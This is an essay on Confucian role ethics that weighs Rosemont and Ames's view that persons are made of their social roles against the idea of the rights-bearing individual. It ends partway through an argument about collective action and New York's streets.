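# Confucian role ethics and the rights-bearing individual

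## The two views and where they come from

The American philosopher Henry Rosemont Jr. and the Canadian-born philosopher and translator Roger Ames use the name "Confucian role ethics" for their reading of the early Confucians and the moral theory they draw from it. On their view, a human being is the sum of the roles he or she lives in relation to particular other people, such as daughter, teacher or neighbour, and living well means living those roles well. They call such a human being a role-bearing person. They argue against the idea of the rights-bearing individual, who is free, rational and self-governing, and whose claims on other people do not depend on having any role towards them.

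Most Western readers will be more familiar with the view of the person as a rights-bearing individual. Rosemont traced this idea from Descartes's reflections on the thinking self, through Locke and the American and French declarations of the eighteenth century, to the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. His former student Bockover (2018), in *Self and Social Roles as Chimeras*, goes back further, to Aristotle's definition of human beings as rational animals, but she takes Kant to be the main target. Kant's person governs himself by reason, a capacity he has in himself and does not get from society.

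In *Confucian Role Ethics*, Rosemont and Ames (2016) use the term "foundational individualism" for the assumption that this individual comes first in ethics and politics. They apply it very broadly, to Rousseau and John Rawls but also to Marxism, care ethics and philosophers such as Alasdair MacIntyre, Michael Sandel and Charles Taylor, who made their names partly by criticising the idea of an isolated self.

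### The texts and their vocabulary

Most of the Confucian side comes from four old books. The *Analects* is a collection of sayings and short conversations of Confucius, whose traditional dates are 551–479 BCE. Scholars dispute the book's date. The Han dynasty historian Ban Gu credited it to Confucius's disciples and their pupils, which would make it the oldest record of his teaching. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confucius* recounts that the classicist Zhu Weizheng pointed out in 1986 that no surviving text from before the second century BCE refers to the book explicitly. The three early copies that archaeologists have dug up all date from about 60 to 45 BCE. The encyclopedia concludes that the core of Confucius's teaching is "historically underdetermined", meaning that the sources support more than one coherent doctrine. This uncertainty affects any modern account of what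 "the early Confucians" believed, including Ames and Rosemont's.

Mencius, the second great figure of the school, lived from 372 to 289 BCE by the traditional dates, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mencius* give around 390 BCE as a more likely birth date. His disciples, or their disciples, probably compiled the book named after him. He taught that human nature is good, meaning that everyone starts with undeveloped tendencies towards virtue. Xunzi, in the third century BCE, taught that human nature is bad, and trusted in studying the classics and practising ritual. The *Classic of Family Reverence* (*Xiaojing*), which older translators call the *Classic of Filial Piety*, is a short dialogue between Confucius and his disciple Zengzi, probably from the fourth or third century BCE.

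The standard list of roles comes from *Mencius* 3A4, where Mencius says that people who have food, warm clothes and comfort but no instruction come close to being animals, and so must learn five human relations. Each relation has its own standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius* translates as follows: affection between father and children, righteousness between ruler and ministers, distinction between husband and wife, precedence between elder and younger, and faithfulness between friends. Three of the five are family relations, and only friends meet as equals. Rosemont conceded that the classical texts put women in basically subordinate roles.

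Modern sympathisers revise the list of relationships. Bockover's version is parent and child, older and younger sibling, spouse and spouse, official and citizen, and benefactor and beneficiary. Replacing ruler and minister with official and citizen is a bigger change than it looks, because a ruler and his minister knew each other, whereas an official and a citizen usually never meet.

Three Chinese terms recur in everything that follows.

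*Ren* (仁) is humaneness. In *Analects* 12.22, Confucius says that it is caring for others, and many translators write "benevolence". Rosemont translated it as "human kindness" in 1991, he and Ames used "authoritative conduct" in their 1998 *Analects*, and they later settled on "consummate" or "consummatory" conduct. Their translations have moved away from a trait inside someone and towards something people do with one another. They treat *ren* as a verbal noun, a sort of "person-ing", because they find it often unclear in the Chinese whether the word denotes a person or that person's conduct.

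*Li* (禮), ritual propriety, first meant formal ceremonies such as burnt offerings of food and wine to one's ancestors. It widened to cover etiquette, such as how to greet a guest, and eventually ethics in general. *Li* requires the right attitude as well as correct form. In *Analects* 3.26 Confucius cannot bear to watch ritual without respect or mourning without sorrow. Its rules also have exceptions. Mencius allows a man to break the rule against touching his sister-in-law if she is drowning (4A17). For Ames and Rosemont, *li* is the shared form through which people live their roles. A host, for example, receives and sees off a guest in ways that both recognise, and without some such forms it is hard to say what being a host would mean. *Li* is supposed to sustain harmony (*he*, 和), an order in which different parts adjust to and improve one another.

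*Xiao* (孝) is filial piety. In *Analects* 2.7, Confucius complains that people take it to mean feeding their parents, though they also feed their dogs and horses; *xiao* also requires respect. His disciple Youzi calls *xiao* the root of *ren* (1.2). Ames and Rosemont translate it as "family reverence" to avoid the Christian associations of "piety". *Xiao* is not simply obedience, because the tradition also obliges a child to object when a parent does wrong.

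### What a claim-right is

Nothing in this vocabulary corresponds to a right. Rosemont complained, with some justice, that the philosophers who most often use the word seldom define it, and he quoted the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin admitting that explaining a right as an entitlement "uses rather than explains" the concept. The dispute with role ethics needs only one fairly narrow sense, the claim-right, which is an entitlement of one party that places a duty on another and that the holder may demand or waive.

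Suppose a woman locks her bicycle outside a railway station. Everyone who walks past has a duty to leave it there. If a man takes it, she may demand it back or let the matter drop, as she chooses. She doesn't need to know him or have any role in relation to him. Her freedom to sit on a nearby bench is weaker, because nobody has a duty to keep the bench clear for her.

A son's duty to his sick mother is different. If she tells him not to trouble himself, few Confucians would conclude that he may stay at home. The duty comes from their relationship, and her permission does not cancel it.

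Rosemont described the common view of human rights as the view that people have these rights solely because they are human, whatever their sex, age, abilities, time or place. He thought that someone could give up this idea and still believe in human worth. The business ethicist Patricia Werhane had reasoned that human beings have rights because they have inherent value. Rosemont replied that people can believe in inherent human value without having the concept of rights, and gave the early Confucians as an example.

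### From a Festschrift essay to a theory

Role ethics began with Rosemont's essay "Rights-Bearing Individuals and Role-Bearing Persons", which he wrote in 1990 for a volume in honour of Herbert Fingarette and published in 1991. He drew partly on an earlier paper on rights. Fingarette, an American philosopher, had written on insanity, alcoholism and criminal responsibility, and also a short book on Confucius. Rosemont noticed that Fingarette hardly ever used the concept of rights, even on legal questions, and guessed that reading early Chinese thinkers had influenced him.

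Much of its argument is about words. Classical Chinese has no term for "moral", "freedom", "autonomy", "individual", "choice", "duty", "rights" or "ought". One missing word would prove little, since a translator can look for the nearest equivalent, but Rosemont argued that such words work in clusters. Modern moral philosophers need most of the English cluster to state their problems, while the Confucians stated theirs with a different one, built around *ren*, *li* and *xiao*. Anyone who reads the Confucians through the English cluster will therefore miss what they had to say.

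The lack of a word for rights is a good reason for care in translation, but I doubt that it shows much more. Rosemont and Ames themselves write, in an essay on translation, that Chinese has no term for the God of the Abrahamic religions, yet has every resource needed to give a fair account of the idea. If so, a Confucian without a word for rights might still be able to understand and accept them.

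The modest aim in 1991 was to help Western-trained philosophers read the old texts better by picturing role-bearers in them. Ames took up the idea and placed the family at its centre. When the two men began translating the *Analects*, they still wrote about roles in terms that could fit free, autonomous individuals. They say the work changed their minds because they found many passages about people conducting themselves in roles, and none that described those people in terms of freedom or autonomy.

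By the time they translated the *Classic of Family Reverence* (2009), they were ready to drop the idea of the autonomous individual altogether, for three quite different kinds of reasons. They could no longer make sense of what such a self would be. They thought roles could do everything useful that rival ethical theories do, so by Ockham's razor the concept of the individual was unnecessary. And they had become convinced that societies that put individual freedom first have less equality and social justice as a result.

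Ames and Rosemont then wrote three books separately. Ames worked out the terms in *Confucian Role Ethics: A Vocabulary* (2011). Rosemont's last book, *Against Individualism* (2015), is the polemic of the three. Its reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews divides it into five chapters on the troubles of individualism and five on the Confucian alternative. In *Human Becomings* (2021), Ames put the conception of the person first, arguing that whether Confucian ethics counts as role ethics depends largely on which conception the interpreter presupposes.

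### An interpretation and a proposal

Rosemont and Ames explicitly defend two theses, either of which could be true without the other. The first is historical. It holds that classical Confucianism is best interpreted as an ethics of roles, rather than of principles or character traits, and has no close Western counterpart. Many scholars disagree and read it as a virtue ethics related to Aristotle's. The second thesis is a proposal for the present, that a suitably modified role ethics can do what the standard theories do well while avoiding their faults.

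In *Against Individualism*, Rosemont remarked that he could simply retitle the book, with a subtitle presenting it as an approach to moral philosophy based on "a creative misreading" of early Confucian writings. That concession doesn't matter to a reader who only wants a workable ethics, but it creates a problem for an argument Rosemont made in 1991. He had argued that rights-based philosophy grew out of a culture covering no more than a quarter of the human race, and that a would-be universal ethics should take in the assumptions of the rest. A misreading of Confucius cannot stand in for those assumptions. The concession would help Ames even less, since his stated goal is to let the tradition speak with its own voice.

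The two theses also get confused in the other direction. Rosemont and Ames argue that if individualism obstructs social justice, we do not help the early Confucians by ascribing it to them, because they would then have little to offer a world of poverty and inequality. This may be a reason to hope that the texts contain something else, but it is not evidence that they do.

### Three questions about the unit of a good society

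To ask whether the individual or the role-bearing person is the basic unit of a good society is to ask several things at once:

- What is a person? Ames and Rosemont answer with what can be called the constitution claim, that social roles and relationships constitute a person.
- What justifies a moral claim? Here their answer is the source claim, that ethical norms come from those same roles and relationships.
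- Who has legal standing, meaning who can own property, sue, vote or face trial in their own name?

Rosemont and Ames move quickly from the nature of persons to the source of norms. They say that association is a fact and that roles are the particular forms it takes. Since there are good and bad spouses and teachers, they argue, roles guide conduct as well as describe it. But someone could accept this about spouses and teachers and still think that some moral claims, such as a stranger's claim not to be tortured, have another source.

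People combine the answers in different ways. Bockover agrees with Rosemont that we have no core self apart from context and relationships. But she keeps autonomy, because without it the members of a disadvantaged group could not think critically about customs that serve the majority at their expense, or give reasons for changing them. A. J. M. Milne, a philosopher of human rights whom Rosemont cites, takes a person's rights to be whatever is due to him as a member of a community, so the source of rights is social but their holder is still an individual. People who share a picture of the person can also have very different politics. According to a notice of *Against Individualism* (2015) in the *Review of Metaphysics*, classical liberals and their libertarian and communitarian critics are "ontologically of a piece".

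A defender of rights may also reply that the rational, autonomous individual is a norm for how we ought to regard people, rather than a description of them. Rosemont expected this reply and saw that listing the ways real people depend on one another would not refute it, but he had further arguments.

Legal standing is the easiest to separate from the rest. A company can own a warehouse and sue over it, though nobody believes that it reasons or has a family. For centuries, English common law merged most of a wife's legal standing into her husband's, but the judges who applied it did not doubt that she was a person or that people could wrong her. Lawmakers could accept everything Rosemont says about persons and still let each adult sue in her own name, or believe firmly in autonomous selves and still give one vote to each household.

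## Whether persons are made of their roles

Rosemont gave the claim that persons are made of their roles its best-known wording in a 1991 essay, which he and Ames reprinted in their joint book. He imagined asking the ghost of Confucius to tell him who he was. The ghost would begin by saying that Rosemont was the son of Henry Sr. and Sally Rosemont, a relationship that began at his birth and would only partly end with their deaths. He was also a husband, father, grandfather, friend, teacher and colleague. "I am the totality of roles I live in relation to specific others," Rosemont concluded. A full list of these roles would leave "few discernible loose threads" from which to piece together a free, choosing self.

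Rosemont wrote of living roles rather than playing them. An actor who plays Hamlet is somebody else when he goes home, but Rosemont denied that there was anybody else behind his roles as father and husband. These roles also involved particular people. He was Samantha's father, not just a father, and he was her father to her friends and teachers as well as to her. When some roles change, he argued, others change too, "literally making me a different person". If his wife died, for example, a bachelor friend might invite him on a three-month cruise, which the friend would never suggest to a married man.

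The cruise shows that losing one role changes how other people treat a man, but not that he becomes a new man. The friend presumably wants Rosemont's company because they have known each other for years. The complete list of roles would distinguish Rosemont from everyone else alive, but so would his fingerprints, so this doesn't show that he is made of his roles.

### Human becomings

Ames (2010) gives a fuller theory in *Achieving Personal Identity in Confucian Role Ethics*, where he contrasts two questions. The Greeks asked what a human being is, and their most persistent answer was a permanent, ready-made soul. The Confucians asked how someone becomes fully human, and answered that people do so by cultivating their relations with family and community. Ames therefore prefers the term "human becomings".

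Ames explains the view he rejects with an analogy from the American philosopher William James. "Climate" is only a name for a certain group of days, but people talk as if the climate lay behind today's low temperature and produced it. Ames thinks "self" and "soul" mislead in the same way, because they make the coherence of a person's roles and habits sound like a separate thing underneath them.

However, the analogy does not explain what makes a set of roles belong to one person. Days belong to the same climate because they occur in one place, so a wet Tuesday in Glasgow is part of Glasgow's climate, not Cairo's. The obvious candidate for what unites a person's roles is a single living body with a single course of experience. Ames partly accepts this. He calls each of us "the sum of the roles we live", but he also says that an account of his own identity must include his relationships as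 D. C. Lau's student, Bonnie's husband, and Jason and Austin's father as well as his body. If his identity includes his body as well as his roles, it is more than the sum of those roles. Ames replies that the living body and the life of ritual and relationship are two ways of looking at the same thing.

Ames also describes the person as a focus in a field. In a village of forty people, each villager deals with the other thirty-nine, so the whole village enters into each life, but it enters the midwife's life differently from the tax collector's. For Ames, the field is the village and ultimately the whole world around it, and the midwife is that field as it comes together in her. What she makes of herself, in turn, changes the village for everyone else.

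In *Theorizing "Person" in Confucian Ethics*, Ames (2016) gives "focus" the role that other philosophers give to agency, and bases this view on a doctrine of internal relations. A relation is internal when the things it connects would not be what they are without it. A book's position on a table is an external relation, because the book stays the same if someone moves it to a shelf. Ames holds that all of a person's relationships are internal, and that no identity exists before them.

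Personhood is then something people achieve to different degrees. John Ramsey (2016), in a critical survey of role ethics, calls this the achievement thesis, which holds that full personhood is an achievement of *ren*, or humaneness. Ames points out that most acorns and eggs get eaten rather than growing into oaks and chickens. An acorn needs the right soil and weather, and often a gardener, to become an oak, and an infant needs the help of a family and a culture to become a person.

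### Four claims that are easy to run together

Rosemont and Ames acknowledge that philosophers of every school accept that other people strongly influence us. They mean to say more than that, and it helps to see how much more. Here are four claims about Rosemont and his daughter, from the weakest to the strongest:

- Roles shape character. Bringing up Samantha may have made Rosemont more patient. This is a claim about causes, and hardly anyone would dispute it.
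- A person must have some roles. Rosemont could not have been a person without any relationships at all, but he might have had different ones.
- A person must have the very roles that he has. Without Samantha there might have been a man very like Rosemont, but that man would not have been Rosemont.
- Roles constitute the person. Being Samantha's father is part of what Rosemont consists of, and the rest of him consists of other roles.

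The last of these, the constitution claim, implies that Rosemont must have the roles he has, which implies that he must have some roles. Neither implication holds in reverse. Something can be necessary to a man without being part of him. For example, two and two make four wherever Rosemont exists, but that fact is not part of him. Jennifer Wang, who has examined role ethics using contemporary metaphysics, points out that Ames often opposes "constitutive" to "contingent". If his worry is that other theories treat relationships as contingent, a claim that they are necessary would be enough to answer it.

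The classical texts give most support to the weaker claims. When Confucius says that virtue always has neighbours (*Analects* 4.25), he implies that people need company to become good. Xunzi says that animals have fathers and sons but not the love between them, and that divisions of role are part of what makes people human, which comes close to saying that a person must have some roles. Neither passage implies that a person is the sum of his particular roles.

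The source claim, that ethical norms come from roles, is also separate from the claim that persons are made of their roles. A lifeguard has a duty to watch the pool because of her job, but nobody thinks the job makes her who she is. She would still be the same person if she resigned and no longer had that duty.

### Ray, Anna and Brian

Wang tests the claim that persons are made of their roles with the case of a man called Ray. Ray is married to Anna and looks after her when she is ill. They later divorce amicably, and Ray marries Brian. Does Ray, now Brian's husband, deserve credit for having looked after Anna?

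Everyone agrees that he may be a different person in the everyday sense. A man who gives up drinking may become a different person too, but his wife has not acquired a second husband. Philosophers call this a qualitative change, and they distinguish it from a difference in numerical identity, where there are two people rather than one. In *Against Individualism*, Rosemont wrote that marriage, fatherhood and becoming a grandfather had changed him, and that as his roles changed he would become "quite literally a different person". If he meant numerical identity, an awkward argument follows:

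1. A person is the totality of the roles he lives in relation to specific others.
2. A different totality is a different person.
3. Ray has a different totality of roles after he divorces Anna and marries Brian.
4. So Brian's husband is not the person who looked after Anna.
5. Only the person who did something deserves the credit or the blame for it.
6. So Brian's husband deserves no credit for looking after Anna, and would deserve no blame if her husband had neglected her.

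Ray is a spouse both times, but that doesn't help, because the first premise ties each role to a particular person. Someone might attack the fifth premise because we praise a teacher for what her pupils achieve. But we praise her for her own good teaching, and according to this argument, Brian's husband did nothing for Anna.

Confucians have their own reason to resist the conclusion that a change of roles makes someone a different person. In *Analects* 17.21, the disciple Zaiwo complains about the three years of mourning that a child owes a dead parent. Confucius replies that Zaiwo's parents gave him three years of constant care when he was an infant. This reply works only if the adult Zaiwo is the same person as the infant who received the care. If he had become numerically someone else when he married or had children, he could truthfully say that he had never received it.

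The easiest way to defend Rosemont is to read his "literally" loosely. Just after the sentence about becoming a different person, he attacks the idea of an essential self that stays constant through every change in life. That may have been his real target, and a man without an unchanging core can still be the same person after a divorce. But on this reading, "my roles make me who I am" looks like a vivid way of saying that roles shape character, which Rosemont's opponents already believe.

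### Which roles count

Another way to avoid the problem is to say that only important roles constitute a person. Few people would accept that Ray becomes somebody else whenever he chats with a new cashier. In *A Comment on Confucian Role Ethics* (2012), the political theorist Daniel Bell made the general objection that some social relationships are more contingent than others. Ames accepted the difference in his reply, *Author's Reflections and Responses* (2012), but treated it as one of degree. He said that all our roles help to constitute us, but that we "invest more heavily" in some than in others, and those do most to form us.

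The idea that people invest themselves in their roles is sensible as an account of character. A woman who has spent thirty years running a school has put more of herself into it than into her tennis club, and it has probably changed her more. The idea is harder to use as an account of identity, because investment comes in degrees, whereas nobody can be 60 per cent the same person as someone else. The word "invest" also suggests someone who already exists and decides where to put his efforts, and Ames wants no such figure behind the roles. He could say that earlier relationships and habits do the investing in later ones. That is reasonable for an adult, but it still treats the habits as belonging to one continuing life.

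Ramsey thinks the line between major and minor roles will be hard to draw, and proposes a fixed list. He counts the five relationships in Mencius as constitutive because they involve family and intimacy and last a long time, though he grants that the relationship between ruler and subject is an exception. A list is clearer than a scale, but Ramsey's reasons don't fit every relationship on his list and would fit some that it omits. Bockover counts her teacher Rosemont among the people who made her who she is, yet the five don't include teacher and pupil.

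Neither proposal helps Ray, because husband and wife are on Mencius's list and most people invest heavily in a marriage. As Wang says, wherever role ethicists draw the line, some people will cross it during their lives, and the argument will apply to them.

### The statue and the clay

Wang's own suggestions start from a distinction between persons and biological humans. Role ethicists seem to use "person" to mean something like a moral agent, someone who can act well or badly and answer for it. A biological human is an organism and can remain the same one through marriage and divorce. So the biological human survives Ray's divorce, even if the person does not.

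She uses an old puzzle to connect the organism with the persons. Charlie makes a statue from a lump of clay, then squashes it. The clay survives but the statue doesn't. Since one thing can't both survive and not survive, some philosophers conclude that the clay and the statue were two things made of exactly the same matter. They say that the clay materially constitutes the statue, meaning that the statue depends on the clay without being identical to it. In the same way, one organism might materially constitute first Anna's husband and later Brian's.

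Ray's roles determine which person the organism makes up at a given time. This relation differs from the one in the constitution claim, because Ray is not made of his roles in the way a statue is made of clay. The proposal is consistent if the two relations are kept apart, but there must still be someone who gets the credit for nursing Anna.

Suppose the organism receives the praise. Wang, following the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, suggests that a body can have some properties because the person it constitutes has them, just as the person has a certain height because the body does. But an organism that deserves praise, has obligations and lasts through every change of role looks very much like the independent self that Rosemont wanted to abolish.

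Suppose instead that the credit passes to Brian's husband, because the organism that makes him up also made up the man who nursed Anna. That connection seems too thin. If a sculptor wins a prize for a bust and then remakes the clay into a teapot, the teapot has not won a prize. Ray's claim to credit is surely better than the teapot's, probably because he remembers sitting up at night with Anna and still largely has the character that led him to do it. Those are facts about a continuing agent, and shared matter alone isn't enough to make them true.

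### A person as long as a life

Wang's other suggestion uses four-dimensionalism, the theory that objects have parts in time as well as in space. On this theory a person, like a football match, has earlier and later parts and is never wholly present at one moment. One version would still produce a string of short-lived persons, each sharing some stages with the organism, and it would explain credit even less well than the clay does. But a role ethicist can say that Ray is the whole life. Ray-with-Anna and Ray-with-Brian are then two stretches of one person, and that person looked after Anna.

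This gives up Rosemont's remark about becoming literally someone else, but it fits much of what he and his allies say elsewhere. Bockover writes that Rosemont's death made her a different person, but that she has not lost the part of herself that exists because of him. Ames says that people can know someone's potential only after that person's particular story has unfolded. In *Analects* 2.4 Confucius looks back over his life, from setting his mind on learning at fifteen to following his heart without overstepping the bounds at seventy. He plainly takes the boy and the old man to be the same person.

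If Ray's lifelong roles constitute him, he could not have had different ones. It would then be false that Ray might never have met Brian, although we would ordinarily say so. The organism might never have met Brian, but it would then have belonged to another person's life. Anna, likewise, could not have existed without marrying Ray. A woman who thinks she should never have married her violent husband would be wishing for something impossible, because she would not exist to benefit from a life without that marriage. This is a bad result for an ethics that has to help people decide which roles to take on.

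A weaker claim gives the same benefit: Ray can last as long as his life without having all his roles necessarily. If memory, character and a living body connect the two stretches of his life, then he nursed Anna, and he might also have stayed single. But then something other than his roles connects them, and we have given up the claim that his roles constitute him.

### A hermit, a newborn and an estranged daughter

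If a person must have some roles, a man who has lived alone in the mountains for thirty years and broken off every tie is no longer a person. Wang accepts this for a true recluse, but adds that the man still exists because the organism is still there. Rosemont thought that we are never really alone and that we have relations with the dead as well as the living, so he could have given a gentler answer, that the hermit is still his parents' son.

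If having had parents is enough for a role, the hermit has one, but so does everyone else, for life and whatever they do, and the claim that persons need roles excludes nobody. If a role counts only when someone lives it, as Rosemont's wording suggests, the hermit has none, and the theory implies that he is not a person. But if a hiker found him with a broken leg, he could explain what happened or lie about it, ask for help and thank her. He could act well or badly and answer for it, which is what being a person meant in this debate.

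The newborn is a better case for role ethics. Ames says that the first lesson of infancy is how much human beings depend on one another, and he is right that no baby grows into a speaking, reasoning adult by herself. But she doesn't yet live any roles, although her parents live theirs towards her. On the achievement thesis she is therefore at most the beginning of a person, which is harmless only if "person" means someone mature. People also use the word for anyone whom others can wrong, and in that sense she is already a person. A nurse who carelessly drops her wrongs her, not only her parents. Role ethicists can say that full humaneness takes a lifetime to achieve, provided that they don't make a baby's moral standing depend on achieving it.

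The constitution claim captures something true about a woman who has not spoken to her father for twenty years because he beat her. He is still part of her history, and being the daughter who left may explain a good deal about how she treats her own children. But if she is nothing besides her roles, it is hard to say what in her judged that she should leave. *Confucian Role Ethics and Relational Autonomy in the Mengzi*, also by Ramsey (2016), raises a more general form of this worry. Norms constitute roles, and many social roles have been oppressive. If roles constitute persons, then an oppressive norm is part of the person it harms.

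Ames replies with the story of the legendary sage Shun. Shun's father was a bad man, but Shun could draw on the example of the emperor Yao, which his culture had preserved. He didn't need a self outside all relationships to see what was wrong with his family, because he had seen something better through another relationship. This is a good but incomplete answer. Many people who leave bad homes can name the teacher or aunt who showed them another way to live. But Shun had two models and followed one, so he still had to compare the alternatives his relationships gave him.

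### The subject who lives the roles

Rosemont called the independent self a chimera. Arguing from experience, Bockover replies that roles are chimeras too, because people construct them and ideas of what a family or a gender is have varied across times and places. This alone is a weak objection, since people also construct money and can still pay rent with it. Rosemont and Ames could agree that every role has a history and still maintain that we consist of roles.

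Her other argument is stronger. She says that each of us is an embodied subject who is aware of feeling, growing and dying, and aware that other people are subjects too. Parents, friends and places fill this awareness from the start, so it is hardly private in the way Descartes's thinking self was. She also distinguishes having a capacity from using it. Human beings in general can reason for themselves and live in roles, so neither ability makes anyone a particular person. People become particular by using both abilities over time, and each affects the other. Someone learns to think from the people who raise her, and may later think critically about how they did it.

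Ames would object that Bockover has reintroduced an agent separate from her conduct, a separation he and Rosemont reject. But Bockover's subject need not be separate from what she does. A swimmer can be wholly involved in swimming and still be the one who swam yesterday and is tired today. Ames comes close to this view in his account of the twentieth-century Confucian philosopher Tang Junyi. He says that human beings have an internal perspective on their own development and become aware of themselves through their relations with others. If so, Bockover's subject owes her existence to relationships but is not simply the sum of them.

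Bockover adds the moral worry that if I am a person because of you, I may come to care about you mainly as a means of making myself better and more respectable. People who believe that persons are made of their roles need not think this way, but they could, so a relational view of the self doesn't guarantee unselfishness.

### The version that role ethics needs

Role ethicists need to say that Ray owed Anna care because he was her husband. The source claim would support this even if the marriage had not changed him. They also need to say that the same man can later take credit for the care, or feel ashamed if he failed her, which requires a person who continues to exist after the marriage ends. Finally, they want to say that relationships are more than useful extras for people who could have developed without them. The infant's dependence on others is enough to support that.

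A weaker version than Rosemont's meets all these needs. Human beings become persons through relationships with others, and their roles continue to shape them and give them duties. But a continuing, embodied and self-aware human being lives those roles and can survive the loss of any of them. This version keeps most of what is attractive in "human becomings", and it keeps focus and field as a description of how a life takes shape, though not as a full account of what a person is.

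Rosemont and Ames hoped to show that the autonomous individual does not exist, so that a theory of rights would have nobody to attach the rights to. They would have to give up this argument if they accepted the weaker version of the claim that persons are made of their roles, because it leaves a subject who can reason about her roles and have claims of her own. A defender of rights could accept the weaker version without changing her mind.

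## The arguments against the rights-bearing individual

Rosemont's other arguments against the rights-bearing individual do not depend on the claim that persons are made of their roles. He argued that rights are a local Western idea, that they go with an unrealistic picture of human beings, and that they make societies more selfish and less equal. He set out most of these arguments in his 1991 essay and in a later paper on human rights.

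### No word for rights

The argument from language starts with a rule about evidence that Rosemont stated in 1988. *The Lexical Fallacy*, an online discussion among scholars of Chinese philosophy, quotes the rule: the only way to show that an author held a concept is to find a term for it in his text. The argument then runs as follows:

1. We may credit an author with a concept only if his text contains a term that expresses it.
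2. Classical Chinese has no term for "rights", "choice" or "autonomy".
3. So we may not credit the early Confucians with the concept of rights.
4. Nobody can have a morality based on rights without the concept of rights.
5. So, as far as anyone can show, the early Confucians had no morality based on rights.

Rosemont argued that if a language has no word for "moral", its speakers cannot have moral principles, and so cannot have moral principles that conflict with ours. He thought that when an American condemns something an early Confucian would have approved of, the two are judging by different standards, and it is a mistake to call this a moral disagreement.

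Bryan Van Norden, a philosopher who works on early Chinese thought, calls it a fallacy to infer that people lack a concept because they lack a word for it. Hardly any English speakers know the word "aglet", he points out, but nearly all of them have the concept of the tip on the end of a shoelace. Aristotle wrote about virtues for which Greek had no name.

*The Lexical Fallacy* includes some defences of Rosemont. He wrote "term", which can include a phrase, and Aristotle had a phrase for his nameless virtue. Aglets are also easy to notice and point to, unlike rights. One contributor suggested that two people share a concept only if they draw the same inferences with it. On this view, a carpenter who has a word for a three-cornered piece of wood but never uses it in a proof doesn't have Euclid's concept of a triangle. This is a better defence than counting missing words, and it explains why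 Rosemont put so much weight on clusters of terms.

People may have a concept of rights without a word for it if they draw the inferences that go with a claim-right, for example that its holder may waive it. Seung-hwan Lee, a philosopher at Korea University and author of *A Dialogue between Confucianism and Liberalism*, makes this point about the Confucians, arguing that a practice of entitlement can exist without the word.

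Suppose a farmer in Confucius's time lends his neighbour an ox until the new moon. When the day comes, the farmer may ask for it back or let the neighbour finish ploughing first. If the neighbour keeps the ox without permission, the village takes the farmer's side. The farmer has every element of a claim-right, even though neither man has a word for it.

Someone on Rosemont's side could reply that rules can carry penalties without giving anyone a claim. A driver who parks in front of a fire hydrant has to pay a fine, but no particular person can excuse him from it. Perhaps the villagers who make the neighbour return the ox are likewise upholding good custom rather than the farmer's entitlement. We can find out by asking whether the farmer can end the neighbour's duty by saying "keep it". If he can, the neighbour owed the duty to him. We can't tell from a dictionary of classical Chinese whether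 the early Confucians recognised such cases.

The linguist and legal scholar Deborah Cao (2017) takes a position close to Rosemont's, that classical Chinese language and culture had no equivalent of the word "rights" or the concept. This is plausible if "rights" means human rights. The farmer's claim is not a counterexample in that sense, because it comes from a loan. The historian Wang Gungwu, in *Power, Rights and Duties in Chinese History*, similarly warns against reading the Universal Declaration's sense of "rights" back into traditional China.

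The argument therefore supports the modest conclusion that the early Confucians didn't base their ethics on rights. But this historical fact is no reason to reject the idea of individual rights. On a common account, the ancient Greeks also had no concept of individual rights, and Europeans acquired one later.

### Nobody is a disembodied chooser

Rosemont complained that since Descartes, Western philosophers had reduced the human being to a mind that calculates and chooses. They treated everything else about a person, such as her body, her family and her native language, as an accident. Rosemont thought this picture was false of everyone he had ever met, but he also argued that it could not be true of anyone:

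1. Human beings act for purposes.
2. Nobody can have a purpose without valuing something.
3. Reason can put our values in order and find ways to achieve them, but it cannot create them.
4. So a mind that consisted only of reason would have no purposes.
5. So no human being is a mind of that kind.
6. Theories of rights describe human beings as minds of that kind.
7. So theories of rights misdescribe human beings.

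The idea that reason cannot create values comes from David Hume, who argued that no conclusion about what we ought to do follows from facts alone. Kant tried to derive morality from reason, but Rosemont thought Kant's principles were purely formal and ruled out only self-contradiction. Many Kantians would disagree, because Kant also held that every rational being is an end in itself, which looks like a value.

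A defender of rights doesn't have to settle that dispute, because she can give the reply Rosemont expected, that the autonomous individual is a norm and not a description. She would say that people divided by culture share the capacity to reason, so treating everyone as a reasoner gives them something in common. Similarly, a judge ignores a defendant's family connections without believing that he has no family.

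Rosemont answered that this norm is meant to resolve moral disagreement, which may hardly exist between cultures, and that it fails to do so within a single culture. He held that two peoples disagree about morality only if they use much the same concepts and reach opposite verdicts, and he suspected that this was rarer than anthropologists had suggested. But it happens all the time in the United States, where both sides of the abortion dispute appeal to basic rights and neither can persuade the other. He suggested that the language of rights might itself be preventing them from agreeing.

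However, the abortion debate counts against the language of rights only if people would do better with a different language. If both sides talked about roles instead, they would have the same argument. One side would say that a pregnant woman is already a mother and has a mother's duties, and the other would say that she becomes a mother only if she has the child.

Rosemont's answer also deals with only one reason for treating people as autonomous. The judge has a different reason, which is that if she starts to consider family connections, the defendant with a powerful uncle will go free.

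Some feminist philosophers object to the picture of the lone chooser as strongly as Rosemont did, but they keep the idea of autonomy. Jennifer Nedelsky and others have developed accounts of relational autonomy, on which people learn to govern themselves through relationships with parents, teachers and friends. Bockover's remark that we can later criticise the people who taught us to think fits this view. If the view is right, the fact that nobody is a disembodied chooser is no objection to autonomy.

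In a footnote, Rosemont acknowledged some common ground with feminism. He found it paradoxical that a patriarchal society had produced an idea of the person so close to one the psychologist Carol Gilligan associated with women, in which attachment matters more than separation. He thought this strengthened the Confucian case, but it strengthens the case for relational autonomy at least as much, since that view also centres on relationships.

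Rosemont did not want to give up the word "freedom" entirely. In his later paper, he called it an achievement and wrote that we begin to be truly free only when we want to fulfil our obligations. This account fits a son who enjoys looking after his mother, but it works less well for a wife who has learned to want whatever her husband orders, because it makes her freer than a wife who obeys resentfully. A believer in relational autonomy would first ask how she came to want this and whether she could have said no.

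### The streets of New York

Rosemont took another argument from the theory of collective action, which studies why groups fail to get things that all their members want. In 1991, he described the streets of New York as filthy, full of drugs and dangerous. Everyone in the city would gain from better streets, including people who had done nothing to improve them. In numbered steps, Rosemont's argument is:

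1. Nobody can keep other people from enjoying clean and safe streets.
2. A rational, self-interested person helps to clean the streets only if her own help brings her more than it costs her.
3. Each New Yorker's help would cost her more than it would bring her.
4. So if New Yorkers are rational and self-interested, none of them will help, and all of them will be worse off than if everyone had.
5. Rights-bearing individuals are rational and self-interested.
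6. So a city of rights-bearing individuals will have bad streets.

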